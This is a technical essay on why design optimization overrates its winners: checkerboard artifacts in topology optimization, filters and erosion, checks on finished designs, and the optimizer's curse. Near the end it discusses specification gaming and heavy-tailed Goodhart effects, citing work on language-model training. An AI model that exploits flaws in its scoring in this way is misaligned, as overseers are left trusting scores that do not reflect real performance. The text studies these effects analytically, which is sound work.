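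One remedy for checkerboards is a finer analysis mesh, which gives each design square several finite elements. Tyburec, Doškář and colleagues (2021) used it in *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering*, where the optimizer could choose the elastic properties of the material at every point. They found checkerboards in this kind of optimization too, including in previously published results.

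Refining the mesh once may not be enough. With four elements per square, the conducting checkerboard calculated earlier still appeared about two and a half times as conductive as uniform half-density material.

### Filtering a small checkerboard

A density filter replaces each square's density with a weighted average of the densities around it:

$$\tilde{\rho}_e = \frac{\sum_i w_{ei}\,\rho_i}{\sum_i w_{ei}}, \qquad w_{ei} = \max(0,\; R - d_{ei}).$$

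*R* is the filter radius, and *d*ₑᵢ is the distance between the centres of squares *e* and *i*. The table shows a filter with a radius of 1.5 squares applied to a solid square inside a checkerboard.

| Squares in the average | Weight of each | Total weight | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square itself | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Four edge neighbours | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Four corner neighbours | 0.086 | 0.343 | 1 |

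The filtered density is (1.5 + 0.343)/3.843 = 0.48 for a filled square and, by the same calculation, 0.52 for an empty one. The filter turns the checkerboard into an almost uniform grey and lowers its computed conductivity from 0.50 to about 0.13, so the pattern no longer offers any advantage in the search.

Hägg points out that these filtered densities are the physical design. They determine how the structure behaves, so the material limit should apply to them and the manufacturer should build from them.

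For squares near the edge of the region, part of the filter lies outside, and Bourdin tried three ways of handling this. Counting the outside as empty prevents a square at the edge from becoming fully solid. Averaging only over the squares inside, as the formula above does, tends to force high densities at the edge. He therefore extended the design past the edge by reflecting or repeating it.

A perimeter limit restricts the total length of the boundary between material and empty space. Replacing one round hole with 100 smaller ones of the same total area makes the boundary ten times as long, so the limit stops the holes from multiplying. *A critical review of established methods of structural topology optimization* (Rozvany, 2008) also lists limits on how steeply the density may change.

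All these restrictions can exclude good designs along with false ones. Rozvany calls mesh independence a "mixed blessing" because a finer mesh can no longer reveal finer detail. If a workshop can make members 1 millimetre thick but the filter allows nothing thinner than 5 millimetres, the search may miss a better structure.

### Penalizing error and designing for erosion

Pimanov and Oseledets added a multiple of the estimated finite element error to the compliance, without changing which designs were allowed. In their experiments, checkerboards disappeared once the multiplier reached about 0.01. The extra gradient calculation nearly doubled the amount of computation.

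With a large enough multiplier, the new score is an upper limit on the true compliance, but the proof covers only designs without corner contacts or similar patterns in grey material. It therefore excludes checkerboards, which the penalty is supposed to prevent. Pimanov and Oseledets found that strong penalties led to designs close to the ones the proof covers, but they could not explain why.

Another approach requires the design to work even if manufacturing makes it slightly thinner or thicker. The program filters the densities, then pushes those below a threshold towards 0 and those above it towards 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives the intended design, or blueprint. A higher threshold gives an eroded version, and a lower one gives a dilated version. The design is scored by its worst-performing version, much as a circuit tested on several chips can be scored by its worst result.

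This can remove a hinge that filtering alone leaves. Suppose two large solid regions meet at a corner and the filter radius is three squares. After filtering, the two solid squares at the contact have a density of 0.55 and the two empty ones have 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 restores the original contact. A threshold of 0.65 makes all four squares empty and disconnects the mechanism, so the eroded version fails and the optimizer has to produce a thicker connection.

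In *A Comparative Study on Robust Topology Optimization of Design-Dependent Pressure-Actuated Compliant Mechanisms*, Sarkar and Kumar (2026) designed an inverter and a gripper using blueprint and eroded versions of each, and limited the strain energy of the eroded version. In all their results, the eroded version moved further than the blueprint because thinner parts bend more easily. Optimizing for movement alone may therefore not discourage a weak hinge until erosion cuts through it.

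Sarkar and Kumar repeated the searches with elements of four, eight and nine nodes. The gripper's computed movement was 160 with four-node elements, compared with 120 and 117 with the other two types, and the four-node design had a very different shape. Either the four-node search found a better gripper or the simpler elements overestimated its movement. Sarkar and Kumar report each design's performance only on the elements used to optimize it. Analysing the four-node gripper with nine-node elements would show which explanation is right.

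### What has a proof and what rests on practice

Bourdin proved that the density-filtered compliance problem has a solution and that some sequence of finite element solutions converges to a solution of the continuous problem as the mesh gets finer. Hägg extended the existence result to a large class of nonlinear filters.

These problems can have several local optima, and convergence to one of them doesn't show that finite elements can approach the others. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* proves that, for every isolated local or global optimum, some sequence of finite element optima approaches it. It also proves that the unfiltered densities need not contain checkerboards. But an optimizer won't necessarily find such a sequence, and the proof doesn't give the size of the error on any particular mesh.

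The sensitivity filter has a weaker mathematical basis because it averages the gradient over neighbouring elements but leaves the densities unchanged. The optimizer then generally does not follow the gradient of the score it reports, so it may stop at a design that is not an optimum of that score. Rozvany describes filtering of this kind as "highly efficient but partially heuristic".

Bourdin claimed only some similarities between the two filters in his 2001 paper, but later wrote on a web page, *Filters*, that the gradients of his density-filtered problem are exactly those in the original sensitivity filter. The paper's claim is safer, because his formula calculates stiffness from filtered densities, while the sensitivity filter uses the original ones. Later work interprets the sensitivity filter, under suitable conditions, as a gradient with a different measure of distance between designs.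 This helps explain why the filter works, but doesn't extend the convergence proofs to it.

Programs can also be tested on problems with known answers. When only a tiny fraction of a plate may be solid, its best layout approaches a truss that mathematicians can calculate exactly. Rozvany recommends running the program repeatedly with less material and more elements each time, extrapolating the results, and comparing them with the exact truss. He objects to the common practice of accepting a vague visual resemblance.

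### Structures proposed by neural networks

Some newer methods train a neural network on optimized structures to predict new ones. A separate finite element analysis can check the predictions, but the choice of statistics affects how reliable the method appears.

*TopoMamba* (2026) compares the compliance of each predicted structure with that of a SIMP design for the same loads. It excludes structures whose compliance error exceeds 1,000%, and describes this exclusion as common practice. Such a structure is more than eleven times as compliant as the reference, probably because its load path is broken.

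Suppose a network predicts 500 structures, of which 490 have an error of 2% and ten have an error of 5,000%. The average error is 102%, but it drops to 2% if the ten are excluded. An engineer also needs to know that one structure in fifty failed. *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) includes failures in the average, reports how many structures have errors above 30%, and measures floating material separately, but its median leaves the failures out.

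The analysis is independent of the network, but it may have the same flaws as the finite element model that produced the training designs. *eCNNTO* (2026) shows a beam with isolated pieces and corner contacts, designed by an earlier network, DLTOP. The eCNNTO network considers neighbouring elements together and avoided both faults in that test. A coarse mesh could still overestimate the stiffness of corner contacts, so the predicted designs also need an analysis on a finer mesh.

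Physical tests are a stronger check. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes beams whose shapes had to match a text description and support a simulated load. The researchers printed three copies of each design and bent them. The design optimized only for physics had the lowest compliance both in simulation and in the bending tests. The researchers measured compliance differently in the simulation and the tests, so the comparison supports the ranking but not the predicted values.

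### Checking a finished design

The optimizer selects the final design by its score on one model, so the design needs a new analysis. The engineer should first turn the grey densities into a clean boundary and check that the volume hasn't changed. The choice of boundary alone can noticeably change the result. In *Smooth geometry extraction from SIMP topology optimization* (2025), a gripper's deformation energy was 115.6 kilojoules in the original SIMP model, 102.1 after a new method extracted a smooth boundary, and about 95 with a conventional method.

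Next, the engineer should mesh the new shape and refine the mesh until the result stops changing much. *Model-Informed Joint Material-Structural Optimization of Hard-Magnetic Soft Materials* (2026) reports that the displacement from the coarsest mesh of a wheel differed from the finest mesh's value by 15.4%, while the mesh chosen for the study was within 0.8%. The finest mesh also has some error, so these percentages measure only how closely the meshes agree.

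Switching to a different element type can reveal errors that the original type hides. In *PDE-Constrained High-Order Mesh Optimization* (2025), the tip displacement of a cantilever was 1.18 with linear elements and 1.38 with quadratic elements, even though the program had adjusted the mesh for accuracy in both cases. *Assessing Finite Element Choice in Structural Topology Optimization* (2026) compares element types by estimated error as well as compliance, which helps show whether a better score reflects a better structure.

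Checking a design with a different solver but the same elements mainly tests the software, so a near-perfect match may mean only that both programs made the same approximation. *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision* (2026) compares its code with the commercial solver MAPDL on ten optimized designs. When both programs used the same element, their displacements agreed to within about four parts in ten billion. When each used its usual element, compliance differed by 0.32 to 1.0% and peak stress by up to 4.6%.

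The last step is to build and test the design. *Minimum-weight frames under subresonant harmonic excitation* (2026) describes a plastic frame of about 17 grams that had to carry a 20-gram mass and have no natural frequency below 30 Hz. Using six times as many elements changed the first three predicted frequencies by at most 0.1 Hz. The researchers then printed the frame and measured its vibrations with and without the mass.

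| Test | Predicted | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mass, first mode | 30.0 Hz | 30.33 Hz | +1.1% |
| With mass, second mode | 126.7 Hz | 133.23 Hz | +5.2% |
| With mass, third mode | 256.1 Hz | 266.30 Hz | +4.0% |
| Without mass, first mode | 63.74 Hz | 65.32 Hz | +2.5% |
| Without mass, second mode | 179.69 Hz | 185.81 Hz | +3.4% |

The frame met its requirement, and for a printed part, its measured frequencies agreed well with the predictions. They were all slightly high, which the finer-mesh analysis had not predicted. Small differences in thickness could be responsible, because the frequency of a bare beam is proportional to its thickness. Printing a 2-millimetre beam 0.1 millimetres too thick would raise its frequency by 5%. The frame was a fairly easy case, because its model was made of beams and had no grey elements or corner contacts.

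Agreement between a model and a test at a single load can be misleading. *Topology-Optimized Pneumatic Soft Actuator* (2026) reports tests of two printed actuators. At the design pressure of 20 kilopascals, one moved slightly further than predicted. But its measured movement rose almost in a straight line with pressure, while the model predicted a clear curve. A design that has to work over a range of loads should therefore be measured across that range.

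## Why search selects for errors in its own scoring

An evaluator whose errors average zero over all candidates can still overrate the winning design, because a design whose score is too high is more likely to be selected. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006), which describes it in decision analysis, where people choose among projects by their estimated value.

### The optimizer's curse

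In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, each of three alternatives has a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate by 0.85.

The effect gets weaker when the alternatives really differ. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best alternative 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, an error in the simulation that Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in a published correction.)

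The curse doesn't depend on normal errors. Let *x*\* be the truly best design and *x̂* the one with the highest score. If every design's score is unbiased, then

$$\mathbb{E}[s(\hat x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[s(x^*)] \;=\; f(x^*) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[f(\hat x)].$$

The winner scores at least as high as every other design, including *x*\*. The score of *x*\* equals its true performance on average, and no design performs better than *x*\*. The winner's expected score is therefore at least as high as its expected performance.

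Normal distributions also show how large the effect is. Suppose true performance *f* and error *e* are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances *a* and *b*. For a design with score *s*,

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid s] = \frac{a}{a+b}\,s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{b}{a+b}\,s.$$

If true values and scoring errors have equal variances, half of the winner's expected score is error. With variances of 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. The highest true value among the thousand designs is 3.2 on average.

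Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods that adjust each estimate for its reliability. Here that means halving every score, which predicts the winner's performance correctly on average but doesn't change which design wins. The adjustment can change the winner if some scores are less reliable than others. A design that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected performance of 2.0, while one that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected performance of 2.4. An antenna engineer could make this adjustment when a tangled tree of wires scores slightly higher than a Yagi.

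### When a few errors are very large

In the normal example, a larger search makes the winner's score more misleading but still finds a better design. Rare, large errors can make a larger search find a worse one. The last column of the table adds an invented fault that gives one candidate in 1,000 a false bonus of 10 points, regardless of its true performance.

| Candidates tested | Winner's score, no fault | Winner's true performance, no fault | Winner's true performance, with the fault |
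|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

With 10,000 candidates, about ten have the bonus, and one of them almost certainly wins. The search in effect picks the best of ten designs, which is a worse result than searching only 100 would give. With a million candidates, about a thousand have the bonus, and the search can again pick a good design from among them.

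This recovery depends on the bonus having a fixed size. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit, and their probability falls only slowly as they get larger. If performance is normally distributed and error is heavy-tailed, a score of 20 almost certainly comes from error, because an error of 20 is far more likely than a performance of 20.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of language model training. They assume that error is independent of performance and consider all candidates that score above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than performance's, the candidates' expected performance returns to that of a random candidate as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and performance has no upper limit, their expected performance rises without limit.

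El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that a high correlation between score and performance offers little protection when the scoring error is heavy-tailed. With such an error and a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. With normal errors and the same correlation, the score stops being informative at about one candidate in 50 billion, by their formula.

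Some of the antenna errors described earlier can grow without limit. With jtklenke's formula, a simulated impedance of −25 ohms gives a standing wave ratio of −2, but an impedance of −0.01 ohms gives −5,000. A search for the lowest ratio would select the second antenna. By contrast, Thompson's tone score had a maximum, so no error could raise a circuit's score far above that of a perfect circuit.

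### Errors that a search can reach step by step

All of these calculations treat errors as random, but a checkerboard's error is a property of the design. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 10-by-10 grid are perfect checkerboards, so random sampling would practically never produce one. A gradient method can reach one in small steps because the computed score improves along the way.

A small change to a design alters its score by

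$$\Delta s = \Delta f + \Delta e,$$

so the search accepts a change that makes the design worse whenever the error grows by more than the performance falls. In the conducting checkerboard, moving the densities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the true conductivity by 0.035 and raises the error by 0.114. The score therefore rises by 0.079. For compliance, the error is the squared finite element error, and Pimanov and Oseledets consider it quite natural that gradient steps favour such "false minima".

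Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal calculation to errors that are related to performance. If *c* is the covariance between the two, the winner's expected performance is a fraction

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

of its score. They analyse the case in which performance varies more than error, where this fraction is always positive. If error varies more, the same algebra can give a negative fraction. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so a design that scores 4 has an expected performance of −1. The fraction is negative when *c* is below −*a*, which means that each unit of lost performance comes with more than one unit of added error, on average. This is the trade that the optimizer makes at every step towards a checkerboard.

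If an error comes from random noise, averaging four independent tests halves its typical size. But a finite element program gives the same compliance every time it runs on the same design and mesh, so repeating the test can't reveal that the value is wrong.

### Three ways a score can mislead

In the formula *s* = *f* + *e*, the term *e* covers every kind of error, but an engineer needs to know an error's source to find it. The earlier cases suggest three sources.

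| Source of the error | Earlier cases | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A true measurement under too few conditions | The tone circuit, which worked in its own corner of the chip; the simulated OR gate whose output never had to fall | Repeat the measurement in new conditions |
| An instrument or formula that responds to the wrong thing | Oscillators that aliased a harmonic; irregular pulses that earned a full score; the plain wire that scored above zero | Measure the same device with a different instrument or formula |
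| A model that is false for the chosen design | Checkerboards; crossing antenna wires; hinges made of one node | Use a finer or different model, or build the design |

Using a simulator does not by itself put a case in the last row, since SPICE simulated the OR gate correctly.

The evolved radio fits the first two rows because the test was too short and the formula also rewarded signals that the circuit did not generate.

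The inverter that relied on an oscilloscope is harder to classify, because the instrument was part of the problem but measured the voltage correctly. The circuit did work as an inverter while the oscilloscope was connected. Every test included a path to 0 volts through the oscilloscope, so the inverter belongs with the designs that were measured under too few conditions. Another oscilloscope with the same input resistance would not have exposed the fault.

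### Searches on learned models

Surrogate models make these errors easier to study, because researchers can compare thousands of predictions with a more accurate calculation. In offline model-based optimization, an engineer has a fixed set of designs with known results and can't test new ones during the search. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) describes the usual method as training a neural network on these results and then following its gradient.

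*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that the best designs are often unlike those in the data, so the search moves to where the network is least reliable. *WingBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents search for aircraft wings, found that its surrogate's error varied most in the regions towards which optimization pushes. Testing the network on held-out designs from the original data doesn't measure this error. In *HFORD* (2026), a surrogate for inductors on radio-frequency chips was accurate on held-out designs and predicted that the chosen design would match the target almost perfectly, but a full electromagnetic simulation showed that the design missed it.

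*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked both scores during a search. The surrogate's score for the best DNA sequences kept rising, with a sharp jump around iteration 80. The score from a second, more trusted predictor also rose at first, spiked briefly at about the same point, and then declined. Both scores were predictions, so neither shows how the sequences would behave in a cell.

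Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, used tasks for which they knew the true result of every candidate. In one task, the candidates were 1,152 combinations of settings for a machine-learning program, and they had trained the program with each one. They fitted a surrogate only to combinations from the worse half, because offline design often has to extrapolate from mediocre examples. The surrogate predicted a result of 0.43 for the combination it ranked highest, but the true result was 0.34. That result fell short of the best available by 38% of the full range of results.

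Feeding scores back into a search can also make its results worse. In *Fidelity Regret* (2026), language models proposed designs and received scores from a simulator that needs little compute. Regret is how much performance the chosen design gives up on a more accurate reference. It rose from 0.602 after one round of refinement to 0.742 after five, but only when the models received the simulator's scores, so extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. However, the confidence intervals of the two values overlap, and regret was already high after one round.

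A design can fall short of its predicted performance for reasons other than selection. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), three methods changed the shapes of cars until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag. Flow simulations of 20 cars per method gave average reductions of 17 to 21%. The surrogate predicted only the drag from pressure, while the flow simulations also included friction, so the results would have differed even if the surrogate had made no errors.

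Other searches do not seriously exploit errors in their scoring. NeuralFoil is a neural network that predicts the aerodynamics of wing sections, and XFoil is an established program for the same job. In the *NeuralFoil* (2025) paper, sections optimized with either program performed similarly when XFoil analysed them. *ShapeBench* (2026) used NeuralFoil to reduce drag over several flight conditions, and for the four best search methods, its predictions were within 0.5% of XFoil's. The method with the lowest drag according to NeuralFoil also had the lowest according to XFoil.

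NeuralFoil can be exploited too, though. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) used it to design an aircraft's shape together with its landing manoeuvre. The search normally had to stay where the network's confidence was high. Without this constraint, the predicted cost fell from 192 to 160 while the confidence dropped to nearly zero. This strongly suggests exploitation, but the comparison doesn't include the second design's true cost. Whether a search exploits a surrogate depends on the network, the data and the task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

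Agreement with XFoil also doesn't reveal faults that both programs share. *NeuralFoil* cites the aircraft designer Mark Drela on a concave region that optimizers favour in one type of wing section. On the human-powered aircraft Daedalus, the thin plastic wing covering would have lifted off the ribs in that region and formed a bubble. A program that analyses the intended shape can't detect this.

### Creativity, bad specifications or the purpose of the experiment

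People who agree on the facts of these cases disagree about how to classify them. Joel Lehman and colleagues titled their collection of similar stories *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains a list of examples of "specification gaming", which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended result. Thompson removed the usual design rules so that his search could use physical effects that designers exclude.

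Much of this disagreement is about the intended performance *f*. In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell contrast an engineer, who starts with a clear goal, with a tinkerer, who often has none and makes something workable from whatever is available. Judged as tinkering, the radio is a success because it uses a signal that nobody had meant to provide. But the experiment had a clear goal, a 25 kHz oscillator, and the radio did not meet it.

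Bird and Layzell also compare circuits that depend on one laboratory to organisms that specialize in an unchanging environment. Like an organism that never leaves its environment, a circuit that never leaves its chip loses little by specializing. But Thompson wanted less specialized circuits, and he went on to evolve them on five chips at different temperatures.

The checkerboard came from an error in the calculation, which neither "creativity" nor "specification gaming" describes well. The search didn't discover any useful physical effect, and minimizing compliance is a sensible objective, so rewriting it would not have been the obvious repair. "Specification gaming" fits the radio better, because the formula never required the circuit to generate its own signal.

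Bird and Layzell say that restricting the freedom that produces these failures also gives up the possible advantages of unconventional designs. This is true of the radio's aerial, which depended on physics that a digital simulation leaves out. But a search can find at least some good unconventional designs without unmodelled physics. Miller and colleagues found unusual, compact adders in a purely digital simulation, and the Space Technology 5 antenna came from a search that could bend only one unbranched wire. Nobody has run the same task with and without each design rule often enough to say how many good designs the rules exclude.

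### Whether stronger search makes the problem worse

The claim that stronger search makes the problem worse can mean that the winner's score becomes more exaggerated or that the winner itself gets worse. The first effect is common. Ma and Zhao prove that, for errors with light tails and an average of zero, the expected overestimate at the winner is at most 2*σ*√(ln *N*), where *σ* measures the spread of the errors and *N* is the number of candidates. With normal errors, the overestimate can grow at about this rate. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

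The second is much less general. In the normal example, the winner's true performance rose from 2.3 to 3.4 over the same range. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score distinguishes poorly among the top candidates, but selecting for it still improves the winner's true performance.

Stronger search also can't do much harm if every error is small. If no candidate's error is larger than *E* in either direction, then

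$$f(\hat x) \ge s(\hat x) - E \ge s(x^*) - E \ge f(x^*) - 2E.$$

If an antenna simulator is never wrong by more than half a decibel, the design it scores highest will be within 1 decibel of the best, however many designs the search tries. That error limit has to hold for every shape the search can reach, so the choice of allowed designs can matter more than the number of tests. Linden's Yagis stayed within the shapes that NEC2 handles well, but his branching trees went outside them.

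Even large errors are harmless if they leave the ranking of designs unchanged. Ma and Zhao prove that choosing the design a surrogate ranks first, from any group of candidates, always gives one within a set tolerance of the best if and only if the surrogate never reverses two designs whose true performance differs by more than that tolerance. Linden's assumption of an infinite ground plane came close to meeting this condition.

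A wider search can make some surrogates safer. Ma and Zhao counted a failure whenever the surrogate overrated its chosen design by more than a set tolerance. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to a third of randomly chosen designs, but their failure rate fell to zero as the search widened. This is probably because these models predict averages of results in their training data. They can't predict a result better than any in that data, so their highest predictions tend to be for designs that resemble good examples in it.

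Ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship and can extend it beyond the data, was less predictable. Ma and Zhao fitted two such models by the same method, and the models overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random designs. When each model was used to select the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, one never failed and the other always did.

An engineer can't tell such models apart by testing random designs. Ma and Zhao recommend repeating the selection instead, drawing a new group of candidates each time and testing only the one the model selects. If 300 such selections all pass, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The result applies only to that model, candidate source and group size, so a retrained model needs new tests.

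Stopping a search early is a less reliable remedy. In the DNA example, stopping before iteration 80 would have avoided the decline. The surrogate's score jumped at about that point, but a jump can also mean that the search has found a better design. An engineer could test the current top-scoring design every few generations and keep the one with the best test result. But this is another selection, so if the tests are noisy, the chosen design's result will again be too high on average. A new test of that design gives an unbiased estimate of its performance under the test conditions.
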